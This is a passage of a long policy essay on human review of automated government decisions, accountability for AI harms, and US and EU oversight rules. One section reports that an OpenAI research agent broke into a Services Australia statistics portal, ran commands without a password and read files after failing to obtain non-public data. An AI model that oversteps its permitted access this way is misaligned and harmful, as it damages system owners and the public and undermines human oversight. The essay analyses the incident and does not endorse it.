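Green's main example of false comfort is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court considered whether judges could use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing. The court worried about the score's errors and about due process. It allowed the score provided that judges kept their discretion and received a written list of concerns about it, and it upheld the sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so one that cannot change any is useless. The court's conditions eased its worries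 but did not make the score more accurate.

His example of shifted blame comes from Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer but not the people who had chosen the system. The chief had said that the system was wrong about 96% of the time. By the condition above, almost any reviewer would improve on such a system. Yet reviewers who caught 40% of its errors would still wrongly approve more than half of its matches, so a system can meet the condition and still be unfit to use.

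Green would object even to perfect reviewers, because they would make it harder to argue that an agency should not use a system at all, such as one that expands surveillance. He does not want to remove people from decisions. Before an agency adopts a system, he would require experiments, first quick laboratory tests with laypeople and then tests with the staff who would use it.

The evidence for this part of Green's case is weaker than the evidence on catch rates. A survey of policy documents shows what the rules permit, but not how many agencies would have rejected a flawed algorithm if they couldn't promise human review. Reviewers also do more than catch errors. A claimant whose payslips burned in a house fire needs someone who can listen to her explanation and act on it. Green himself would leave decisions that need such discretion mainly to people.

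### What reviewers need

Defenders of human oversight reply that many reviewers fail because they work in bad conditions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out four requirements for effective oversight. Reviewers need a way to intervene, the freedom to do so, the information to judge the output, and intentions that fit the role. The EU's data protection supervisor adopts these requirements in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

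From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could override it, but the EDPS describes heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The advisers had formal power to override the algorithm, which Australia's aged care assessors lack.

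Reviewing 10,000 cases at ten minutes each takes about 1,670 hours, roughly one person's working year. An agency that bought the software to save that labor will be tempted to allow reviewers only one minute per case.

The design of a review process can make it easier for reviewers to disagree with the machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when correcting took extra effort or when they thought well of AI. Green notes that asking people for their own judgment before they see the machine's can improve decisions. Some agencies make overrides harder by requiring staff to justify each one in writing and get a manager's approval. This rule probably lowers both the catch rate and the rate of wrongful overturns, so it reduces errors only if it stops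 more bad overrides than good ones.

Explanations help reviewers less than lawmakers hope. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians in which wrong recommendations for antidepressants did more damage when they came with simple, easily read explanations.

Having reviewers practice on errors looks more promising, because reviewers of a good system rarely see any. If a model errs once in 1,000 outputs, someone who reviews 50 a day comes across about one error a month. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training on cases known to be wrong, and says that overriding the system should not harm the careers of staff with volume targets.

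The planted test cases suggested earlier for measuring reviewers would also give them this practice. If reviewers catch 40 of 100 planted cases, their true catch rate is probably between 30% and 50%. Experts can then redo a sample of the decisions that reviewers overturned to see how many were originally right. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argued for compulsory tests of oversight while the EU's act was still a proposal. Gaudeul and colleagues also recommend examining overrides for bias. Their participants had asked for clearer guidance and for feedback on whether their decisions turned out well.

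These tests need an agreed right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a hiring system whose supplier uses a statistical measure of fairness, while EU discrimination law judges each case by its context. A reviewer who departs from the supplier's measure may be making a mistake or applying the law, and a planted case cannot show which.

### Systems too fast to review

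Human review does not help when a system acts faster than a person can read. In 14 seconds of the 2010 flash crash, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts. A person approving one contract every two seconds would have needed 15 hours. Someone monitoring the trades could have done little more, since thousands would have gone through before anyone understood that a price was wrong.

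In a 1983 paper that the EDPS quotes, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called monitoring an automated system "an impossible task". Engineers automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly. Nobody can follow the computer's rules in real time, so the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

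In fast markets, the role left for a person is to set limits in advance. They can cap order size, total position and daily loss, and the software applies the caps at its own speed. Market-wide off switches apply the same idea across many firms. Limits also need testing. In the 2010 crash, the mutual fund company's program had a limit on volume but none on price.

Even in slower work, a person can read ten steps taken by an AI agent, but not several thousand for every task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. The paper also cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A deployer therefore cannot tell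 from a system's accuracy how many reviewers it will need.

### What this evidence adds to premise 2

This evidence supports Premise 2 most where an agency's main check is a person who reads outputs one at a time. The professionals in these experiments let many errors through, and experience and training did not solve the problem. Reading cases one at a time also hides patterns. Suppose a fault doubles the error rate from 5% to 10% for a group that makes up one case in 20. A reviewer who reads 1,000 cases a month, with the catch and overturn rates from the earlier example, would overturn about three of that group's outputs a month instead of two, and would not notice the change.

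But the agency could, by pooling its reviewers' records. Across 100 such reviewers, it would see about 335 overturned outputs in a month instead of about 240, far more than chance would produce. The agency would also run this check internally. So evidence that individual reviewers fail does not show that a deployer would fail if it pooled overrides, planted errors and set limits.

How much reviewers miss in daily practice is also uncertain, because most of these experiments used simulated cases with far more errors than a working system should produce. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a second study, covering 25 earlier reviews, again found little evidence from systems in routine care.

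None of this shows that outsiders would do better, which premise 3 requires. An inspector who read outputs one by one would be open to the same bias as the staff. But an inspector could instead require the agency to measure how often its reviewers catch errors and how often they overturn the system's outputs. The inspector would not need to be better than the staff at diagnosing a patient or deciding a claim to do this.

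## Accountability: who must answer when a system does harm

When a reviewer lets a system's error through, someone has to answer for the harm, and in Detroit that was mostly the detective. Mark Bovens's definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) helps to judge whether that was the right person. He defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

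To be accountable, an agency must face at least the possibility of consequences. These can be informal, such as bad publicity or a call to resign, and they can come from someone other than the body that questions the agency. By this definition, the Commonwealth Ombudsman holds Australia's aged care department to account because parliament can act on his criticism, even though he can't order changes as an institutional overseer could. Publishing information, such as error rates, doesn't make an agency accountable unless a particular body can question it about that information.

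Suppose a benefits agency buys a model that scores claims, and an official signs each refusal. A fault in the model leads her to refuse a claimant who qualifies.

| | Supplier | Agency (the deployer) | Official who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | The agency, under the contract | Courts, the minister, parliament, auditors | Her manager |
| Duty to explain | Whatever the contract requires | Why it refused the claim and why it uses the model | Why she signed this refusal |
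| Knowledge of the fault | Training data and test results | Complaints and results across all claims | One file and one score |
| Possible consequences | Damages or a lost contract | A lost case or a critical report | Discipline or dismissal |

The claimant can appeal against the agency's decision, but she has no contract with the supplier and usually cannot question it. The official faces the most personal consequences, although she knows the least about the model.

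### Many hands

Outsiders often can't tell who in a large organisation contributed what to a decision, because decisions pass through many offices and people leave before their decisions go wrong. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, a phrase he takes from the political theorist Dennis Thompson.

The problem remains even when everyone's part is known. Suppose a wrongful refusal stands only if four things happen to the same claim: the model misreads a document, a clerk fails to notice, the official skims the file, and the appeals desk loses the claimant's letter. Each happens independently to one claim in ten. Out of 100,000 claims a year, about ten end in a wrongful refusal that stands. The official skims 10,000 of the files and only about ten of those end in harm, so she can truthfully say that her skimming does no harm 999 times in 1,000. The clerk and the appeals desk can say the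 same about their own mistakes.

Bovens describes four ways for a forum to deal with this. It can hold the organisation responsible as a single body, make the person at the top answer for everyone, blame any member for the whole, or judge each person by their own contribution. He considers the last the fairest to individuals, but in the example it would produce a few mild reprimands and leave the process as it was. Treating the agency as a single body works better here, because the agency chose a process in which every check fails a tenth of the time. The supplier is a separate body, though, so the two can still blame each other.

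### Behaviour nobody foresaw

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person could predict and control what it would do. If a machine changes its own rules as it works, Matthias argued, nobody has enough control over it to deserve the blame.

Many systems in public services fit this description poorly. A hospital's risk-scoring model usually stays the same until engineers update it, and they can test it first. An agent fits better, since it chooses its steps as it goes. But people can foresee a kind of event without foreseeing the event itself. A zoo can't predict when a tiger will get over the wall, but it knows that tigers can jump. In English common law, the keeper of a wild animal had to pay for the harm it did even if he had been careful.

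A company can therefore be accountable for a harm even when nobody is to blame for it. Bovens's definition requires an explanation and possible consequences, and a company can be subject to both without being guilty. Matthias's argument still limits which consequences are fair. It is reasonable to make a company compensate the victims of a failure that nobody could have foreseen, as a condition of using the technology, but it would be unjust to convict one of its engineers of a crime.

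### The person nearest the accident

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. In Elish's account, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the companies behind it.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which many people first blamed on the operators. A valve had stuck open, but the lamp on the control panel showed only whether the controls had signalled the valve to close.

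Some operators who take the blame are careless, so not all of them are in a crumple zone. The planted test cases described earlier as a way to measure reviewers would help to tell the difference. If officials working under the same conditions miss 60 of 100 planted errors, an agency that disciplines one of them for a real miss is punishing bad luck, but discipline may be fair if they catch 95.

### Are the gaps a matter of choice?

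Some philosophers reply that people create these gaps in responsibility when they write contracts and laws. Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that whether anyone is responsible for a learning machine depends on the arrangements people make, not on how complex the technology is.

A British parliamentary inquiry supports her. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, concluded that AI developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy AI. The committee found that deployers often have less power and money, and that they are not in the best position to identify risks. It wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. The committee of MPs and peers heard from technology firms, campaigners and academics in ten oral sessions and more than 70 written submissions. Their testimony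 is good evidence that suppliers can shift liability, but weaker evidence of how often they do.

Shifting liability can also make harm more likely. Suppose a supplier sells one model to 200 agencies, and a hidden fault will cost each of them £15,000 in compensation. The supplier could find the fault with one £500,000 test, while an agency testing alone would spend £20,000. If the contracts make the agencies liable, none will test, because £20,000 is more than £15,000. The supplier won't test either, because it loses nothing. The fault then costs the 200 agencies £3 million, six times the price of the supplier's test. The agencies could each pay the supplier £2,500 to run that test, but somebody would have to organise all 200, and each would be tempted to let the others pay.

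The committee also found that many regulators deal with some AI harms but no single body coordinates them, so people can be left without redress. It heard about software that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. A data protection regulator can ask whether the employer handled a worker's data lawfully, and an equality regulator can ask whether the software discriminated. If the software simply worked badly, each may reasonably think the case belongs elsewhere. The committee called for an AI Bill and a new regulator. Bovens describes an opposite difficulty, "many eyes", where a public body answers to several forums that apply different standards. A new regulator with no power to coordinate the others would make that worse.

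Johnson's reply works well for the problems of many hands and moral crumple zones. An agency can decide to discipline the manager who allowed one minute per case instead of the official who had only that minute. It can also require the supplier to pay for faults in the model. The reply is weaker for behaviour that nobody foresaw, since nobody can write a clause about a failure they haven't imagined. The parties can still agree who pays for failures the contract doesn't specify. But if nobody kept a record of what an agent did, a court may be unable to establish that it caused the harm, and no rule can supply the missing evidence.

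### Contract terms and liability law

Computer Weekly's *The government's AI push needs clear accountability*, an opinion article by Alastair Williamson-Pound, proposes that contracts allocate risk according to control. A supplier that insists on selling a black box should carry most of the risk, but more should shift to the buyer as the buyer gains information and control. The supplier would be responsible if its new model turned out to be badly biased, and the buyer would be responsible if it mistakenly fed confidential records into a document-search tool. Williamson-Pound's experience as technology chief at Mercator Digital and as a leader of programmes for several British government bodies makes the proposal more persuasive. But a dominant supplier can refuse such terms, and his advice to walk away from suppliers that hesitate over transparency is hard to follow when only a few companies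 sell what the buyer needs.

Contract terms also bind only the parties who signed them, which usually leaves the person harmed to depend on liability law. *When Machines Malpractice* (Usback, 2025) describes how this law applies to health care in Australia. Doctors and hospitals owe patients a duty of care whether or not they used AI, and courts are unlikely to accept reliance on an AI recommendation as a defence. Claims against software developers usually rely on product liability rules in consumer law rather than negligence. Hospitals therefore generally remain the first to answer for harm.

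Suppose software misleads a surgeon and the patient wins A$3 million from the hospital under liability law. If the hospital's contract with the supplier limits the supplier's liability to A$500,000, the hospital bears the other A$2.5 million. The patient is still paid in full, but the supplier has little financial reason to prevent the next accident.

The patient might also lose. A surgeon who sensibly relied on a well-tested tool may not have been negligent, so the patient would have to claim against the manufacturer. Under Australian consumer law, a manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time of supply. Legislators in effect wrote Matthias's gap into the statute with this defence, and they could remove it. The manufacturer would then need insurance, and Williamson-Pound reports that insurers are "nowhere near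 ready". Insurers price risk from past losses, which hardly exist for AI, and they seldom learn enough about how a model works to estimate its faults.

### An agent in a Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers the country's Medicare health scheme. OpenAI both supplied and deployed the agent, and it had no contract with Services Australia for this work. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages the government later gave parliament. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After it failed to get non-public data from another health agency, it found a way to make the portal's server carry out instructions without a password. It read parts of program files and created a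 small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

| Period in 2026 | Days | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Nobody, as far as the emails show |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI's security team |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | Services Australia, and later other agencies |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts the 84 days from 18 June, the US date. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, so it may have known for slightly more than 29 days before emailing the agency.

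OpenAI had no clear legal duty to tell anyone. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* reports that both companies acknowledged they could choose whether to notify the authorities. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had been trying to come up with a standard and that a law could provide one.

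OpenAI had a strong moral duty to tell Services Australia at once, because its agent had caused the intrusion and it alone knew about the flaw. Until the agency repaired the flaw, somebody else could have used it to do worse. Telling the agency privately would not have alerted attackers. The risk of alerting them is a good reason to delay telling the public about an unrepaired flaw, and OpenAI's own framework puts incidents that affect third parties on a "Slow Track" for publication.

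OpenAI's security team also had a duty to tell the company's leadership about the breach. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September and heard nothing about it. Kwon said Altman did not know.

The government was slow as well. OpenAI emailed an inbox for tips from the public. The minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, admitted that staff checked it once a day, and they found the message about 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach only after nine days. The public heard on 24 September. Before then, staff had worried that OpenAI might announce the breach first.

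This case gives critics of outside checks some support. OpenAI found the breach in its own review of billions of agent runs, while the agency whose server the agent had entered did not notice it. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also examine why government systems had missed it. A legal duty to report, which Australia now plans, could have shortened the 29 days between discovery and reporting, but not the 54 days before discovery.

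Australia had no regular forum for questioning OpenAI. Rebecca Johnson, who specialises in evaluating AI at the University of Sydney, told The Straits Times that Australia had "no federal oversight of AI models" (*OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*). The parliamentary inquiry partly filled that role. Kwon answered its questions and Albanese called the incident unacceptable, but the only consequences so far have been apologies and bad publicity. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that police told the inquiry they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also states that the agent broke no current law. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese did not answer directly when a journalist asked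 whether that was why OpenAI had escaped charges.

In November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review, including one that officials consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies whose AI models do harm. A company would be guilty if it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm, even if it never intended what the model did. OpenAI has said that its models took actions it did not intend, but under such an offence a court would ask why the company ran an agent on the open internet without the usual safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) cites the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who doubts that fines can deter such rich companies and wants the people in charge to be criminally liable. Prosecutors would then face the problem of many hands, since they would have to prove what each executive knew.

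The government has published the review's recommendations but not its findings, and Albanese suggested national security was the reason. Marles said the report describes Australia's cyber security agencies as among the best in the world. Nobody outside the government can yet compare that with the report's account of how the agencies missed the breach.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Pentagon investigators put the death toll at 123 children, and a United Nations fact-finding mission put it at more than 150 people.

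Officials familiar with the Pentagon's internal investigation described its findings to Bloomberg. The school's site had once been part of a military compound. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, satellite images showed changes going back almost a decade, and the school had acquired its own walls, entrances and playground. An analyst noticed some of the changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

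According to the officials cited in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the administration's order for an overwhelming assault left less time to settle the targets, and the military had cut its civilian-protection staff. The officials also said that some personnel at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied too heavily on Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that combines satellite images and other intelligence for planners. Those personnel expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence.

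Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting faulty intelligence, according to Hindustan Times. It also said that no evidence shows its software caused the mistake. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when. No published evidence shows that an AI system chose the school by itself.

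These accounts can all be true. Maven may have worked as designed while its users relied on it for a check that nobody had assigned to it. Someone should have noticed the mismatch before the war. Central Command could have tested Maven on sites it knew had changed, and Palantir could have made clear to users what the system did not check. Palantir has since built tools that look for reasons to disqualify a target. They show that such a check was technically possible, but not that Palantir was obliged to provide it earlier. American courts generally refuse to treat repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence, partly to avoid discouraging companies from making them.

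An official who approved the strike could easily become a moral crumple zone, blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. The database listed the target as a military site, and the analyst's warning was recorded elsewhere. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If an analyst needs two hours to check one target against recent images, checking 1,000 would take 250 analysts a full eight-hour shift. Planners had probably prepared many of the targets earlier, when there was more time. But the people who set the pace and cut the staff were senior to whoever approved each strike. Bovens writes that an organisation's conduct often results from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions", and the unconnected database looks like one of these.

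These reports rest largely on unnamed officials familiar with the investigation, so agreement between newspapers is not independent confirmation. Because the Pentagon has not released the full investigation, the public does not know what Maven displayed about the site, what Palantir's contract and training materials covered, how long anyone spent on the target, or whether anyone has faced discipline.

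Neither contract terms nor liability law will help the families, because they have no contract with Palantir and the US government has kept its immunity from damages claims over combat. The fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, but its report is not binding. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, the United States denies the finding and has decided to withdraw from the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports. Laws on AI commonly exempt national security, so a civilian AI regulator could not demand the records either, but Congress could.

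## The oversight arrangements that exist in 2026

A civilian regulator could not have demanded the Minab records, but civilian agencies in many countries now work under written rules for their own use of AI or automated decisions. These rules differ most in how much power they give to anyone outside the agency. American agencies largely check themselves. In the European Union, national authorities will be able to inspect high-risk systems and take them out of use, but not before December 2027. Britain, Canada and Australia rely mostly on agencies to publish which systems they use.

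### The American memo

Federal agencies follow OMB memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which OMB's director signed in April 2025. It requires agencies to adopt AI faster and to control its riskiest uses. It covers AI that agencies build, buy or have contractors run for them. It excludes national security systems and software that only applies rules written by people, so it would not cover an American version of Robodebt.

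The strictest duties apply only to "high-impact" uses. The memo lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact if the AI is a principal basis for a decision. They include deciding who gets a benefit, detecting fraud in government services, screening job applicants and allocating care under public insurance. WISeR's software helps with the last of these, although CMS could argue that the reviewing clinician supplies the basis for each denial. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition can remove the high-impact label by explaining why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

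For each high-impact use, the agency must follow seven minimum practices.

| Practice | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
| Testing | Test the AI before use. Without access to the model, query it or send the supplier test data |
| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, data, costs and effects on rights. A named official signs to accept the risk |
| Monitoring | Look for falling performance and unexpected harm after launch |
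| Training | Teach operators to interpret the output |
| Human oversight | Provide suitable oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe |
| Appeals | Offer affected people a timely human review, "when appropriate" |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment |

People inside the agency do nearly all the checking. A reviewer who did not help develop the system must comment on the impact assessment, but works for the same agency and cannot block the launch. The chief AI officer oversees compliance and is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency. OMB can review what agencies report. Members of the public gain no right to enforce these requirements.

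The chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. Each waiver must be renewed yearly and reported to OMB. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply, and after that they had to stop any high-impact use that did not comply.

### What agencies had done by the deadline

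Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact AI uses in federal agencies' 2025 inventories lacked some of the required information about risk. For the article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done since.

| Agency | High-impact uses in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance entries for all 90 deployed uses, and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
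| Labor | Listed one, and said it had paused or ended any use that fell short |
| NASA | Listed one, with monitoring unfinished and no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one pilot, and gave no information about appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system, and had not met every requirement for its one deployed use |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed uses |
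| Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Published no update |

The deadline had some effect. Veterans Affairs has more uses with the label than any other department, and it reported on every one it had deployed. But a completed entry doesn't prove that anyone did the work well. NASA's spokesperson said the right guardrails were in place, while the agency's inventory showed gaps. Justice and Homeland Security, whose systems can affect people's liberty, were among the departments with no update. Homeland Security had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, pointed out that agencies had been working on similar requirements since the Biden administration issued them in March 2024.

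FedScoop reported that few agencies were using waivers. The Energy Department had one, for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the department did not class as high-impact. Agencies have little need for waivers if they can remove a tool's high-impact label.

### Removing the high-impact label

According to FedScoop, agencies decided that 110 uses on the list of those presumed to be high-impact were not, about one for every four that have the label. Brookings traced uses from the 2024 inventory to the 2025 one and found that, among those the Biden rules had counted as risky, 175 kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, agencies explained the change by saying that the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision.

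Some of these changes are sensible. The Energy Department's two changes involved versions of Microsoft's Copilot, a general office assistant, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and an appeals process for such a tool would protect hardly anyone. The test is harder to apply when AI informs a person who then makes the decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden rules, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. Agencies could answer her question more consistently, but they would have to apply the seven practices to many tools that have little influence on the result.

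In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, told agencies that most AI uses in hiring are not high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reported that the memo covers tools that help evaluate applicants. OPM reasoned that an official supplies the justification for a decision when the official "independently reviews supporting data" and evaluates the logic before adopting the AI's work. It added that human involvement alone is not enough.

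Suppose 2,000 people apply for a job, a tool ranks them, and officials carefully read the top 100 files. The officials can justify each hire, but nobody reviewed the other 1,900 applicants. By OPM's reasoning, the ranking was the basis for rejecting those applicants, so the use is high-impact. An agency that considers only the people it hires will miss this.

The reasoning also depends on officials judging independently, and the experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that they do. An agency could test this by planting errors in the tool's recommendations. But M-25-21 requires testing only for high-impact uses, so an agency that has not labelled a use high-impact has no duty to collect the evidence that would show whether the label applies. Anex-Ries welcomed OPM's clearer instructions but objected that a tool could greatly affect who gets a job by summarising and recommending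 candidates, and still escape the safeguards. OPM's best answer is that agencies had become too cautious to use helpful tools at all, but it also reminded them that the high-impact label does not forbid a use.

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which lends to small firms, is piloting a Palantir system to detect fraud in pandemic loans. According to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), the agency's inspector general believes the system is high-impact, but SBA managers said it was not, even though it could flag loans as fraudulent. The agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses, had not convened its AI governance board, and had left the pilot out of its inventory. It accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, but the inspector general cannot impose the high-impact label. Even with the label, the pilot might qualify for the exemption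 if it stayed small and short. In July the agency said it was expanding its work with Palantir.

### Homeland Security's revisions

Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory in July, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared it with the January version. The border agency removed the high-impact label from a tool that travellers use to prove their identity, without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguards it had listed. The immigration enforcement agency, ICE, moved a licence-plate reader back to "pilot" and deleted its safeguard entries too, although the department had said that the reader became operational in September 2025.

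These changes may have good explanations, since a tool's role can shrink and an agency can scale back a launch. But either change ends the duty to comply, so the reasons matter more here than elsewhere in the inventory. The department did explain another change, to a visa database that officers search.

The update also showed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been running since June 2025, although the January inventory had listed it as not yet deployed. ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated from one to five how likely people were to abscond during their immigration cases. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the score had not helped as intended. The rule may therefore have ended a doubtful system, or ICE may have dropped it for other reasons.

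A revised Homeland Security directive, in effect since September, lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on certain uses, such as relying solely on AI for an arrest or a denial of benefits. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the officer must document the reasons and cannot waive laws or government-wide policy, so M-25-21 still applies. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected in FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* that the waiver requires no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public, and no end date.

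### What inspectors general found

The inspectors general of federal departments come closest to providing institutional oversight of AI in American government. One of them re-examined Medicare insurers' denials, but inspectors general can only recommend changes.

The inspector general for tax administration examined five high-impact AI uses that help the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) choose which cases to work on. Two had no documented impact assessment, and the other three had assessments written under older guidance, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026). Four of the five had no records of data testing, although staff said they had checked the data. All five drew on a data warehouse whose internal web page advises against using it in place of the source systems for operational decisions.

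Under memo M-25-21, the IRS should have stopped in April any AI use that lacked an assessment. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* reported that the agency instead agreed to finish the assessments for "currently deployed" uses by November, which suggests that the systems kept running. IRS managers said in July that the Treasury Department had still not sent them instructions for carrying out the memo.

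USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) concluded that the Department of Agriculture had not fully put the required controls in place. According to MeriTalk's *USDA AI Systems Lack Key Cybersecurity Controls, OIG Finds*, the department missed the April deadline, and 73 of the 82 AI uses in its 2024 inventory lacked the security authorisation that its own rules require. The inspectors could not confirm that the inventory was complete, because the department had compiled it by asking offices to report their own AI uses.

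These three audits partly support premise 3 of the argument, that outsiders would catch more faults, because they found gaps that the agencies had not fixed themselves. But the inspectors mostly examined paperwork, and a model may work well without an impact assessment or be badly biased despite a complete file. None of the audits measured how many people received a wrong decision.

### The military's own arrangements

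The Pentagon runs its own programme, called Responsible AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reported in October 2026 that one office both leads the department's AI development and oversees whether it is responsible. The department counted 378 AI uses in February, and it describes Maven as a flagship project. That month, the office had filled only three of the ten posts in its Responsible AI division, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. The council where the military branches discuss responsible AI stopped meeting in late 2024 and did not resume until August 2025.

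The Pentagon agreed to staff the division and give the council a charter. GAO examined ten selected uses, and most of the military bodies it surveyed had at least begun to set up oversight of them. But GAO can only make recommendations, and the military, the president and Congress hold the power to stop a military system.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act imposes duties on both the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system. In public services, the high-risk list includes systems that assess eligibility for benefits, rank emergency calls or help examine asylum claims. In critical infrastructure, it covers AI used as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

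A provider can argue that a listed system is not high-risk because it only does a narrow or preparatory task and does not materially influence decisions. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. A European benefits agency therefore could not exempt its claimant-scoring model by saying that an official makes the final decision, as an American agency might.

Providers of high-risk AI systems must manage the systems' risks, train them on suitable data, document them, build in logging and human oversight, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make a decision about them, and most of those people can ask the deployer to explain the system's part in the decision.

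Public bodies must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using the system. They must write down how and how often they will use it, who could be harmed and how, who will oversee it, and what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. They must then send the results to a national authority, but the authority does not have to approve them, so the duty is weaker than the public approval that Green proposes. Critical infrastructure systems are exempt from this assessment.

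Under the EU AI Act, most providers of AI for public services will certify their own systems, without an outside inspector. National market surveillance authorities, which already police the safety of products on sale, will check systems once they are in use. They will be able to demand documents and data, order corrections and withdraw a system. Companies that break the high-risk rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but each country decides whether to fine its own public bodies. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

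Hardly any of the EU AI Act's high-risk rules apply yet, so there is no record of compliance with them. The duties for public services were due in August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date moved by a year to 2 August 2028. In the meantime, data protection authorities can ban unlawful processing of personal data, whether or not it involves AI.

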